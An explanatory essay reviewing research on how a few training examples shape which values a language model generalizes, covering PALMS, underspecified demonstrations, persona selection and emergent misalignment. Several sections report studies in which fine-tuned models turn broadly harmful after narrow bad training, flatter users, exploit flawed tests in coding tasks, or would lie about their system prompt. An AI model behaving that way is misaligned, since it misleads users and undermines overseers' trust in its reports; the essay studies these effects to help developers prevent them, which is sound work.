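# How a few training examples determine which values a language model generalizes

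## What a handful of examples can and cannot specify

Developers often shape a language model's behaviour by giving it a small number of example answers to generalize from. Suppose a company writes fifty for a chat assistant, and in each one a user describes something painful, such as a bereavement or a divorce, and the assistant replies kindly and recommends a therapist. The company wants to teach concern for people in distress. But an assistant built to avoid blame by handing every hard conversation to somebody else would write the same fifty replies. The two assistants would behave differently only in cases the examples don't cover. If a user already has a good therapist and wants help wording a letter to an estranged brother, the concerned assistant helps with the letter, while the blame-avoiding one recommends therapy again.

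*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and discusses almost this case. It warns that a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even where the person gains nothing by it, may come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". It reports no experiment on this risk.

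The fifty replies are anchor examples, a small set that a developer uses to try to instil a disposition in a model. A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's answers across subjects, such as candour, partisanship or carelessness about harm. The disposition the model learns from the examples (the inferred disposition) can differ from the one the developer has in mind (the intended disposition), even when every example is correct.

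### How examples change a model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of this already trained model on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The examples are usually pairs of a prompt and the answer the developer would like. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

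L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability. The formula contains the words of the answers and nothing about why anyone gave them. If a concerned assistant and a blame-avoiding one would give those words the same probability, they have the same loss, and the data offer no ground for choosing between them.

Many experiments on openly available models use low-rank adapters, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

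Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The developer puts a few examples in the model's input, and they affect its answers only while they remain there. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for customers, lists shorter prompts among the advantages of fine-tuning, since developers no longer have to include the examples in every request. Very small training sets are common. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

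### Which rule the model picks

Examples are underspecified when they fit several dispositions equally well. Underspecification is easiest to measure on a plain labelling task, and *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measures it with prompts of sixteen examples. In one case, positive film reviews are labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. Both rules fit all sixteen examples, so the test uses items on which they disagree, such as a positive restaurant review. The share of these items that the model labels by sentiment shows which rule it prefers, and a share of 0.5 means it has no preference.

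Across 1,200 such items per comparison, both versions of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) generally followed sentiment, whether the rival rule was topic, length or the final punctuation mark. Inductive bias is whatever makes a model favour one disposition over another when the examples fit both, and it varies between models. On questions about pairs of sentences, the plain version of GPT-3 tended to follow surface cues such as shared words, while the version with further training on instructions followed the meaning. On toxic comments, Si and colleagues saw no clear preference in either version.

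Adding examples that fit only the intended rule is the obvious remedy, but it helped less than one might expect. When the intended rule was the less usual one, the instruction-trained model followed it on 30.5% of test items at baseline, and the clarifying examples raised the average by 21.1 points, to about half. These models are long out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but testing models on cases where the candidate rules disagree is still a sound method.

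### Learning a task and inferring a character

When a model picks the wrong rule for labelling reviews, the harm is mostly limited to mislabelled reviews. Conversational answers leave more to infer, because they are also evidence of what sort of speaker would give them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A persona here is a character, with linked traits and opinions, that a model can take on and examples can bring out.

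If that is right, fifty answers only have to indicate which of the available characters is speaking, not teach a value from nothing. That would explain why so little text can have such a large effect. It would also explain the side effects, since the model takes on the character's other opinions too. The same answers can teach a format while they shift the character.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed answers. In the best-known case, a model trained on answers containing insecure code behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming.

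### PALMS: eighty answers in 2021

The early reference point for anchor examples is a project from June 2021, before today's chat assistants existed, when GPT-3 just continued whatever text it received. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wanted to move GPT-3's answers towards a chosen set of values without retraining it from scratch. The work began with a customer who needed respectful answers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

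The two researchers first listed sensitive topics and chose eight broad categories, including health, relationships, political opinion and terrorism. For each category, they wrote a target position and their reasons for it. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective, because promoting one standard risks reinforcing unattainable ideals. On politics, it should stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake. The positions drew on American law and international human rights law, the perspective the researchers felt able to model.

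For the training examples, Solaiman and Dennison wrote 80 questions, only 10 of which addressed categories where the model had done badly (e.g. "What makes a person beautiful?"). The other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy, including the difference between validation and cross-validation. A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. For each of the 10 pointed questions, they gave the writer an outline of the desired attitude. They left these outlines out of the training text, so the model was trained only on the conclusions and whatever reasons the answers included. The style guide specified an encyclopedic manner, with no first person, feelings or anecdotes.

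The 80 examples came to about 120 kilobytes, roughly one part in five million of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data. The largest model went through them twice, four at a time, for a total of forty weight updates. The set was this size because results in preliminary trials on that model had levelled off at around 60 examples. Those trials measured punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all, so they are better evidence of how many examples it takes to teach a format than of how many it takes to teach values.

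For the test, the authors put five new questions from each category to the models, drew three answers to each question, and had three people rate every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the target position. The raters did not know which model had produced what. These are the averages for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the count of its weights):

| Category | Before training | After training | Gain |
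|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

Every category improved, but not evenly. Solaiman and Dennison published five of the pointed training questions, which concern beauty, likeability, a shouting boss, a cheating spouse and a violent spouse. None concerns terrorism or consent to sex, where the gains were smallest. This is consistent with the effect weakening as subjects get further from those in the training questions, but terrorism also started with the highest score, and eight averages are too few to confirm the explanation.

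Still, the models generalized beyond their training examples, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. Automated toxicity scores fell too. To test whether good prose alone would have the same effect, control models were trained on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, and they scored between the untrained and the value-trained models. General ability hardly changed. On 12 of 18 standard tests of arithmetic, trivia and language, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier score.

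The result that drew the most attention was that the ratings improved more in larger models, across eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that larger models would need fewer examples for the same change. This was a conjecture, because they had compared all the model sizes on a single training set.

The evaluation in *PALMS* had little chance of catching unintended dispositions, a limitation that matters more now than it did then. All 40 test questions came from the eight categories covered by the paper's written positions, and raters scored agreement with those positions, so the evaluation could mainly show whether the intended disposition had grown stronger. There were still a few signs of unintended effects. Asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the trained model condemned terrorism as intended, then excused soldiers who kill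 civilians for a greater good. In a separate count of the words the models most often attached to social groups, some of the old slurs disappeared and some new associations appeared, though a single top word per group is weak evidence either way.

Early responses focused on the resources the dataset required and on whose values it encoded. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) described the heavy human involvement as good progress but noted that it took a lot of labour, time and money. It also called for attention to the values of the engineers, writers and raters. Solaiman and Dennison had raised much the same concern themselves.

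### What small sets move by accident

Later work showed that a small training set can also change behaviour it was not meant to change, even when each answer in it is defensible. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1, a much later OpenAI model, on 200 economics questions with dry, academic, right-leaning answers. They then tested it on subjects absent from the training examples, and its answers moved to the right on criminal justice and the environment. On eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", 28% of its answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

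The comparison sets make this more convincing than a before-and-after measurement alone. Graham and colleagues also trained the model on left-leaning answers to the same 200 questions, which moved it to the left. This second set is close to a matched control, a training set that differs from the first only in the feature under study. A third version, meant to be balanced, moved the model somewhat to the right. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt shifted the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. The effect also appeared in Gemma-3, an openly available Google model, when it was trained with low-rank adapters.

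A careful written description of the target value also doesn't tell a developer much about what else the training will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values and measured the change in others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how far training on one would shift the other (the rank correlation was 0.05, where 1 is perfect). Their training sets held 4,000 to 5,000 examples, at least fifty times as many as PALMS used, so the result may not hold for a handful.

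### The choices a developer makes

Whoever writes anchor examples chooses their topics, the tone of the answers, and the framing. The framing is the text around an answer that explains why it was given, including who asked, for what purpose, and whether the answer should be imitated. The developer can include the reasons for an answer in the training text or leave them out, as Solaiman and Dennison did with their outlines. The developer also chooses the number of examples and how to train on them, including how many passes to make and what other data to mix in. The model learns from an encyclopedic tone or a bare question-and-answer format even if the developer used it out of habit.

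A developer has chosen the anchor examples well if two conditions hold. First, the model gives the answers that the intended disposition would give in held-out domains, on cases where other plausible dispositions would answer differently. Second, behaviour that the developer did not want to change stays the same. Low loss on the anchor examples does not establish either condition, because a model with the wrong disposition can reproduce those examples just as well.

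## Listing the dispositions that the examples fit

Before training on a set of anchor examples, a developer can list every disposition that would produce the same answers. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that gives candid opinions, and writes three examples in which a user shares a poem and asks what the assistant thinks, and the assistant politely says that the ending doesn't work. Those answers fit an assistant that is candid about poems, but they also fit one that is candid about any work people show it, one that finds fault with everything, and one that thinks little of amateur writers.

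For each pair of readings, the developer then looks for a case where the two would lead to different behaviour. A flawed piece of code separates candour about poems from candour about all work, since only the second requires the assistant to point out the flaws. An excellent poem separates candour from fault-finding, since a candid assistant would praise it. If two readings differ in no case that matters, the developer needn't care which one the model learns. The developer can't tell from the list which reading the model is likely to learn, but a simple calculation gives a starting point.

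### A calculation with two readings

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and later Tenenbaum with Thomas Griffiths, described learning a concept from a few examples as Bayesian inference. The learner starts with several hypotheses h about what the concept covers and revises their probabilities in the light of the data D:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h).

Here P(h) is the prior, the plausibility of hypothesis h before any examples. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the examples D if h is true. The posterior is their product, scaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses sum to one.

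Suppose somebody draws examples at random from the cases that the true concept covers. If a hypothesis h covers |h| cases, each case has a probability of 1/|h| under it, and n examples that all fit have a likelihood of (1/|h|)ⁿ. Every example that fits two hypotheses therefore raises the likelihood of the smaller one relative to the larger one, which is called the size principle. Tenenbaum illustrated it with whole numbers up to 100. People who learn that 16, 8, 2 and 64 belong to a concept tend to guess "powers of two", although "even numbers" fits too. There are 50 even numbers in the range and only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the four examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely under "powers of two".

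In the invented case, let "candid about poems" cover 10 kinds of case and "candid about all work" cover 100. Let the prior odds be 1 to 99 against the narrow reading, because few people are candid about poems and nothing else. If the three examples are a random draw from the true concept, the odds of the narrow reading to the broad one become

(1/99) × (1/10)³ ÷ (1/100)³ = 1,000/99,

or about 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow reading. After a single example the odds would still have been about 10 to 1 against it, and after two about even.

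The answer changes if the developer chose to write about poems for an unrelated reason, perhaps because some were to hand. The choice of subject is then no evidence about the concept. A candid answer about a poem is equally probable under both readings, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. One candid answer about code rules out the narrow reading under either assumption, because an assistant that is candid only about poems would never give it.

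The number of kinds of case is invented, and real dispositions have no such number. The calculation also compares only the listed hypotheses, so "finds fault with everything" gets no probability if the developer forgot to include it.

### Where gradient training departs from the calculation

Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that fine-tuning is roughly Bayesian conditioning. On this view, a pretrained model given a prompt implicitly assigns probabilities to hypotheses about who is writing, and training on an answer raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it. They judge this view somewhat too strong for the evidence, and there are specific reasons to expect the probabilities after fine-tuning to differ from those that Bayesian conditioning would give.

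The size principle requires a probability for the prompts as well as the answers, but the usual fine-tuning loss covers only the answers. For example, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) left the users' turns out of the loss in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Adding more poems therefore doesn't help distinguish the narrow reading from the broad one. In this respect fine-tuning resembles the case where the developer merely chose the subject, so the prior mostly determines which reading the model learns. A model may still learn a narrow habit for a different reason, because training on poems can change how it handles features peculiar to poems.

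Repetition matters too. A Bayesian learner gains nothing from reading an example again, while a second pass of gradient training moves the weights further.

The largest difference is that a model uses the same weights for many subjects. In the calculation, all the probability can settle on "candid about poems" and leave every other subject as it was. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that fine-tuning on a few examples often cannot do this. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some other set of inputs. With the scale of the outputs set to one, their bound is

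spillover ≥ c × (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)².

The term ‖r₀‖ is the gap between the model's original outputs on the examples and the desired ones, σ is the greatest sensitivity of those outputs to a change in the weights, and c is a constant. The important term, the overlap γ, is large when every direction in which the examples push the weights also affects outputs on the other inputs. If the gap and the overlap are both large, the outputs on the other inputs must also change.

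Keeping the weights close to where they started doesn't remove the effect, because even a short step in a shared direction changes both sets of outputs, and the proof itself assumes short steps. It also assumes a squared-error loss, which language models don't normally use, and Awasthi and colleagues tested the result on linear and simple non-linear models. Unusually for this subject, the result applies best to small sets of examples, because the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. It covers only the size of the change, so finding out which disposition a model takes from ambiguous examples requires testing models.

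### When a value and a surface feature coincide

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces its test with the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has watched these choices could infer that the patient values being informed, or that the patient likes family doctors. The test measures which inference language models make.

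The test pairs two values, such as avoiding harm and correcting past errors, with two surface features, such as a formal and an informal manner. In the examples, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI agents and always prefers the harm-avoiding formal one to the error-correcting informal one, so the value and the manner predict the choices equally well. The test question swaps the pairing, and the model must predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding informal agent or an error-correcting formal one. The deep value generalization rate is the share of answers that follow the value. A rate of 1 means the model always follows the value, 0 means it always follows the surface feature, and 0.5 is chance.

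Ashkinaze and colleagues used eleven values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They combined these with 20 pairs of surface features that human raters had judged shallow and fairly neutral. They asked each model ten questions for each of the 400 combinations at each of three numbers of examples, for a total of 12,000 questions. They also ran a sample of 1,302 questions with two altered prompts. In one, they told the model to follow the user's underlying values, and in the other, they asked for a short written rationale before the answer.

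| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow values | With written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

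The overall rate was 0.30, so the models followed the surface feature in about seven cases out of ten. Larger models did no better, and the smaller model had the higher rate in three of five comparisons within a model family. Written rationales lowered the rate, apparently because they tended to focus on the surface features.

The number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was 0.31 with the smallest prompts, which held four or five examples (the paper gives both figures), and 0.30 with 20 and with 40. The Bayesian calculation predicts this, because when both readings fit every example equally well, another example of the same kind doesn't change the odds between them. The rate then mostly reflects the model's prior. A developer who adds thirty more examples with the same accidental pairing probably won't change how the model generalizes.

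Models generalized some values more often than others. Tradition reached 0.51 and universalism, concern for everyone's welfare, reached 0.42, while fidelity, here meaning honesty and truthfulness, was among the lowest. In an exploratory correlation, models were more likely to generalize values that they themselves rated as distinctive and less likely to generalize those they rated as popular.

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the surface feature is not always a mistake. Somebody who has chosen a formal agent forty times may well like formality. None of their human experiments gave people the main task, so there is no human score to compare with the 0.30. A check in which they stated the user's value outright is more informative. The models then predicted the value-consistent choice 95% of the time, so they could apply a value they were given, but they either had trouble inferring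 it from choices or gave it little weight.

The benchmark's sets are small, like sets of anchor examples, but its examples appear in the prompt rather than in training, and the model predicts what somebody else would choose without taking on the disposition itself. The models are also several generations old. Models don't always favour the surface reading, since Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 usually followed sentiment over length or punctuation. The safest use of the result is to add any manner, length or format that all the examples share to the list of things the model might learn.

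### Inferring a character

The benchmark measures which reading a model favours by default, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers have offered several explanations, mostly from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault develops a broad one.

Under the persona selection model, one asks what sort of character would respond to the prompt as the training example does, because training on the example makes the assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and afterwards said that the United States has 38 states. The two habits have little in common except that a nineteenth-century writer would have both.

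Part of their argument for expecting this is that deep learning probably favours reusing what exists over building something new. Some character from pretraining could give the answers that developers train on, so adapting a character that the model can already simulate is a simple way to fit them.

A developer who accepts this account judges an answer both by its quality and by what it implies about the speaker. Suppose an assistant must keep its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) confidential. "I don't know what it is" and "I can't tell you" both keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on that answer would make the assistant more likely to lie in other situations. In the poem case, the developer would worry less about covering every kind of work and more about whether a contemptuous critic could have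 given the same answers.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this account against the idea that broad changes accumulate as a by-product of training on a narrow task. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the responses were the same, the difference in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, reflects who is speaking rather than what they are saying. In four unrelated subjects, including code, these differences already lay largely along the same few directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

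Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations throughout. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So a structure that exists before fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment, which must be true for the persona account to hold.

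Removing the directions also reduced the score for the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach from 0.902 to 0.000. This seriously complicates the result. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice of any kind, which would explain why the bad advice didn't spread. The results also all come from one model.

Another of Nadaf's results fits the account less well. In the original work on emergent misalignment, presenting the 6,000 insecure programs as material for a security course largely removed the broad effect, as one would expect if the model were inferring the author's intentions. In Nadaf's runs, the first update on insecure code tilted the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first update on the educational version. But after 375 updates, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the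 time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. At this scale, the finished answers did not show the effect of implied intent that the account predicts.

If examples bring out a character, their effect also depends on which character the model was already playing. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, influences a model's behaviour in every context, alongside more local personas that particular prompts bring out. They taught two models four behaviours, such as flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. The closer the training prompt's internal representation was to the default persona's, the more the behaviour spread to other prompts. The correlation between this distance and how little the behaviour spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B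 and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhao and colleagues then reduced the distance by training a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no special prompt, before teaching it the behaviours under that playful prompt. For flattery, the gap in frequency between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The gap fell from 18.5 to about zero for exploiting flawed tests in coding tasks, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for the goblin behaviour. This suggests that anchor examples in the assistant's ordinary voice are more likely to affect its behaviour everywhere than examples given under an unusual role, and that any mistakes in them will affect it just as widely.

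Besides selecting a character, harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, as Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. If that happened, a developer who saw odd answers after training would be wrong to look for one coherent character behind them.

### The broad solution as the easier one

Another explanation relies on the training process instead of characters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared a model that gives bad advice on every subject (the broad solution) with one that does so only on the subject of its training data (the narrow solution). A model can learn the narrow solution if training penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. Without that penalty, it learns the broad solution, which is more efficient,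 because a smaller change to the weights fits the data equally well, and more stable, because small disturbances to the weights damage the fit less.

This makes "the model prefers the simpler reading" measurable. "Simpler" here means easier for the model to learn, which may differ from simpler to put into words. "Gives bad medical advice" is about as short as "gives bad advice", but if the model already has a direction for harmfulness in general, the broader behaviour can be easier to learn. In the poem case, a developer would expect candour to spread beyond poems by default. To prevent that, the developer would have to take deliberate steps, such as penalising changes elsewhere or adding examples that show the assistant behaving differently on other subjects.

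If the broad solution is so much easier, a model should keep learning it when the same training is run in different ways. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while varying the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the updates changes during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one learned the financial advice at least as well as the other but behaved better on other subjects. On their 320 questions about harmfulness, the largest such advantage was about two points on a 100-point scale. They tried only one model and one dataset, and some other schedule might reach the narrow solution, but it was evidently not easy to reach by varying the schedule.

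Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found the same pattern more widely. They trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and recorded how often the trait appeared there (p_in) and in another subject (p_out). Across models and settings, the two rates lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. The slope β tells how much a trait increases elsewhere as the model learns it in the training subject. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights moved models along the line without shifting it much. A developer could get less spread that way only by teaching the trait less well.

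Restricting which layers of the model could change had a larger effect. After training on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For example, if unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 16% would rise to about 36% at the steeper slope and about 26% at the shallower one.

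This partly supports the ease-of-learning account. Ordinary settings still lead to broad solutions, but training the right part of the model can produce narrower ones without an explicit penalty on other subjects. Traits also differ in how easily they spread. Flattery appeared about as often in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained, so a developer can't assume that candour will spread in the same way as carelessness about harm.

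The persona and ease-of-learning accounts are compatible. The broad solution may be easy to learn because it draws on a ready-made character, and Marks and colleagues come close to claiming this in their argument from reuse. The ease-of-learning account adds something measurable to the persona account, which in turn offers a guess about which traits will be learned together.

### Similarity inside the model

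Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning affects a new prompt to the extent that the model already represented that prompt as similar to the training data. They argue that neither a general direction for misalignment nor an evil persona explains the spread of misalignment.

To test this, they averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts. They then measured how far from that average the activations were for each of 822 test prompts, which came from real conversations and were filtered so that a harmful answer was possible. Next, they trained the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had another model score the harmfulness of its answers to the test prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data got less harmful answers. The average rank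 correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before training.

This similarity exists in the model's activations, and a person reading the prompts may not see it. The result does not conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the similarity of two values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, or Awasthi and colleagues, who found the same for distance between inputs in their small models.

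The format of the training examples strongly affected how much misalignment they produced. Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad medical advice as code, turning a false claim about blood donation, for example, into a function that returned the wrong verdict. They also rewrote the insecure code as conversational advice. The advice versions, which were more like the test questions, produced more misalignment, and the code versions reduced it by 52.5% on average. A developer who accepts the similarity account would therefore write anchor examples in the format where users will encounter the disposition, and would not expect candour in code comments to carry over fully to conversation.

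The sharpest disagreement with the persona account is about where the bad behaviour appears. Li and colleagues reason that if training had simply given the model an evil character, its harmfulness should not depend on how close a prompt is to the training data. They compared models trained on insecure code with the original models, given either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The average correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data was −0.75 for the trained models, −0.08 with the evil system prompt and +0.43 with the eight examples.

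That is evidence against a wholesale change of character. It is weaker evidence against a partial change, in which the model takes on the character more strongly in some contexts than in others, as Zhao and colleagues would expect. The averages for the comparison conditions also combine very different results. With the evil system prompt, the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so prompting has no single typical pattern to contrast with training. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning on a set of examples will affect the same questions as putting them in a prompt.

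Li and colleagues also qualify the evidence for a single shared structure. In their tests, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar among models trained on different kinds of advice, but not between those models and ones trained on code. When they took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found that training had shifted three models in nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, so some of the agreement may come from their common format. The directions Nadaf found before training are harder to explain this way, because one of the four subjects there was code.

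When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test questions, distance hardly predicted how the harmfulness of the answers changed (the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.07). They did better by fitting a direction in the activations to the trained model's scores, but a developer can do that only after training and testing a model. Open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer and also tended to lie closer to the advice datasets, which could explain some of the correlation between distance and harmfulness for those datasets. It could not explain the correlation for insecure code, where open-ended prompts did not tend to lie closer. Similarity is clearly part of the explanation, but these results don't show that it is sufficient.

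Zhang and colleagues used a related method and reached a more modest conclusion. They fitted a statistical model to the activations that test questions produced before the harmful fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. It accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions, so the starting model affects where a disposition will show. As they point out, it can't be the only factor, because different datasets produce different patterns of misalignment in the same starting model.

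This finding doesn't show which of the other accounts is right. Activations before training might predict the outcome because they reflect similarity to the training data or which characters a question tends to bring out, or because some questions leave more room for a bad answer. In testing, a developer can look for questions that the original model already handles unsteadily and include them in the evaluation, without assuming that the answer to every question is equally likely to change.

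### Where the predictions part

Each account would have the developer of the candour examples do something different, and each could turn out wrong in its own way.

| Account | What the developer would do | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Check what each answer implies about the speaker, and add answers that an unwanted character would not give | Changing the apparent speaker or purpose makes no difference to the spread |
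| Ease of learning | Expect the broad reading, and add a penalty or contrasting examples if the behaviour should stay narrow | Training settles on a narrow reading although a broad one takes a smaller change |
| Similarity | Match the subject and format of the examples to the prompts where candour should appear | Candour appears as strongly on distant prompts as on near ones |
| Activations before training | Measure how the original model represents the test questions, and test most where change looks likely | The fitted predictor fails on new questions |

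Much of the existing evidence fits more than one row. The similarity account seems to explain the effect of format, but the persona account might explain it too, because a few lines of code may reveal less about their author's character than a paragraph of advice does. A better test would hold the format fixed and vary what the answers imply about the speaker. For instance, a developer could train two models on the same prompts, one with candid criticism that helps the poet improve and the other with equally accurate criticism that belittles the poet. If the two models then behaved differently towards a user who admits to a mistake at work, the similarity of the prompts couldn't explain the difference.

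The reverse test uses prompts that are similar to the examples but have nothing to do with candour, such as a request to count the syllables in a line of verse. If training on candid criticism of poems makes the model volunteer criticism there too, it has learned to associate poems with fault-finding. Similarity to the examples explains that better than a candid character does, because a candid person would just count the syllables.

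On present evidence, it seems reasonable to use the persona account to decide which dispositions belong on the list, and the similarity account to guess where each will show most strongly. The ease-of-learning account is a reason not to dismiss a broad reading just because every example is about the same subject. None of the three has been properly tested on a set as small as a developer's fifty examples. The insecure-code data contains thousands of answers, almost all bad in the same way, and a model may need far fewer to start shifting or may respond differently to a small set. Nadaf's results hint that the direction of change appears early. The first update predicted how much misaligned answers would gain on different questions, and the pattern was already in place after 20 updates, half the number PALMS used. But the same early pattern appeared with the harmless educational framing, so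 it is better evidence of which questions have answers that shift easily than of which disposition is causing the shift.

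## Choosing the subject and tone of the examples

Tastes, jobs and political views are correlated in the text that language models learn from because they are correlated in people. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022) reviews evidence that liberals and conservatives buy different books about science, watch different television and follow different accounts about music, sport, cars and food. These correlations can exist even when no shared idea connects the taste to the politics. For example, liberals may drink more lattes only because more of them are well-off and well-educated. A model that has learned these correlations can generalize from examples about music or office policy to opinions the developer never mentioned.

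### Economics answers that change views on crime

Graham and colleagues, whose right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on criminal justice, ran the same experiment with sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers on economics, business, workplace policy, music, food safety and diet supplements. The answers were factually defensible, except in one deliberately false set on food. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on each set for four passes, updating its weights after each example, so even the smallest set produced 200 updates.

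In the economics sets, the right-leaning answer to a question about the best tax base is to tax consumption, because taxes on capital distort investment. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth, because both are concentrated among the richest people.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4.1 itself judge the political lean of each answer, from 0 for right to 1 for left. The shift on a question p along a dimension k, such as social values, is

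Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, m_ft) − s̄ₖ(p, m_base),

where s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers, m_ft is the fine-tuned model and m_base the original one. A negative shift is a move to the right. They averaged the shifts over ten categories that the training examples did not cover, such as criminal justice, health, education and cultural taste. The right-leaning economics answers produced a mean shift of −0.19 and the left-leaning ones +0.17, and all ten categories moved in the expected direction both times.

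As a negative control, Graham and colleagues used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these questions barely changed after the economics training, so the judge wasn't simply scoring dry academic prose as political. The control can't show that the change was confined to politics, because questions like the one about jigsaws leave little room for a political answer. Answers about holidays and food also shifted.

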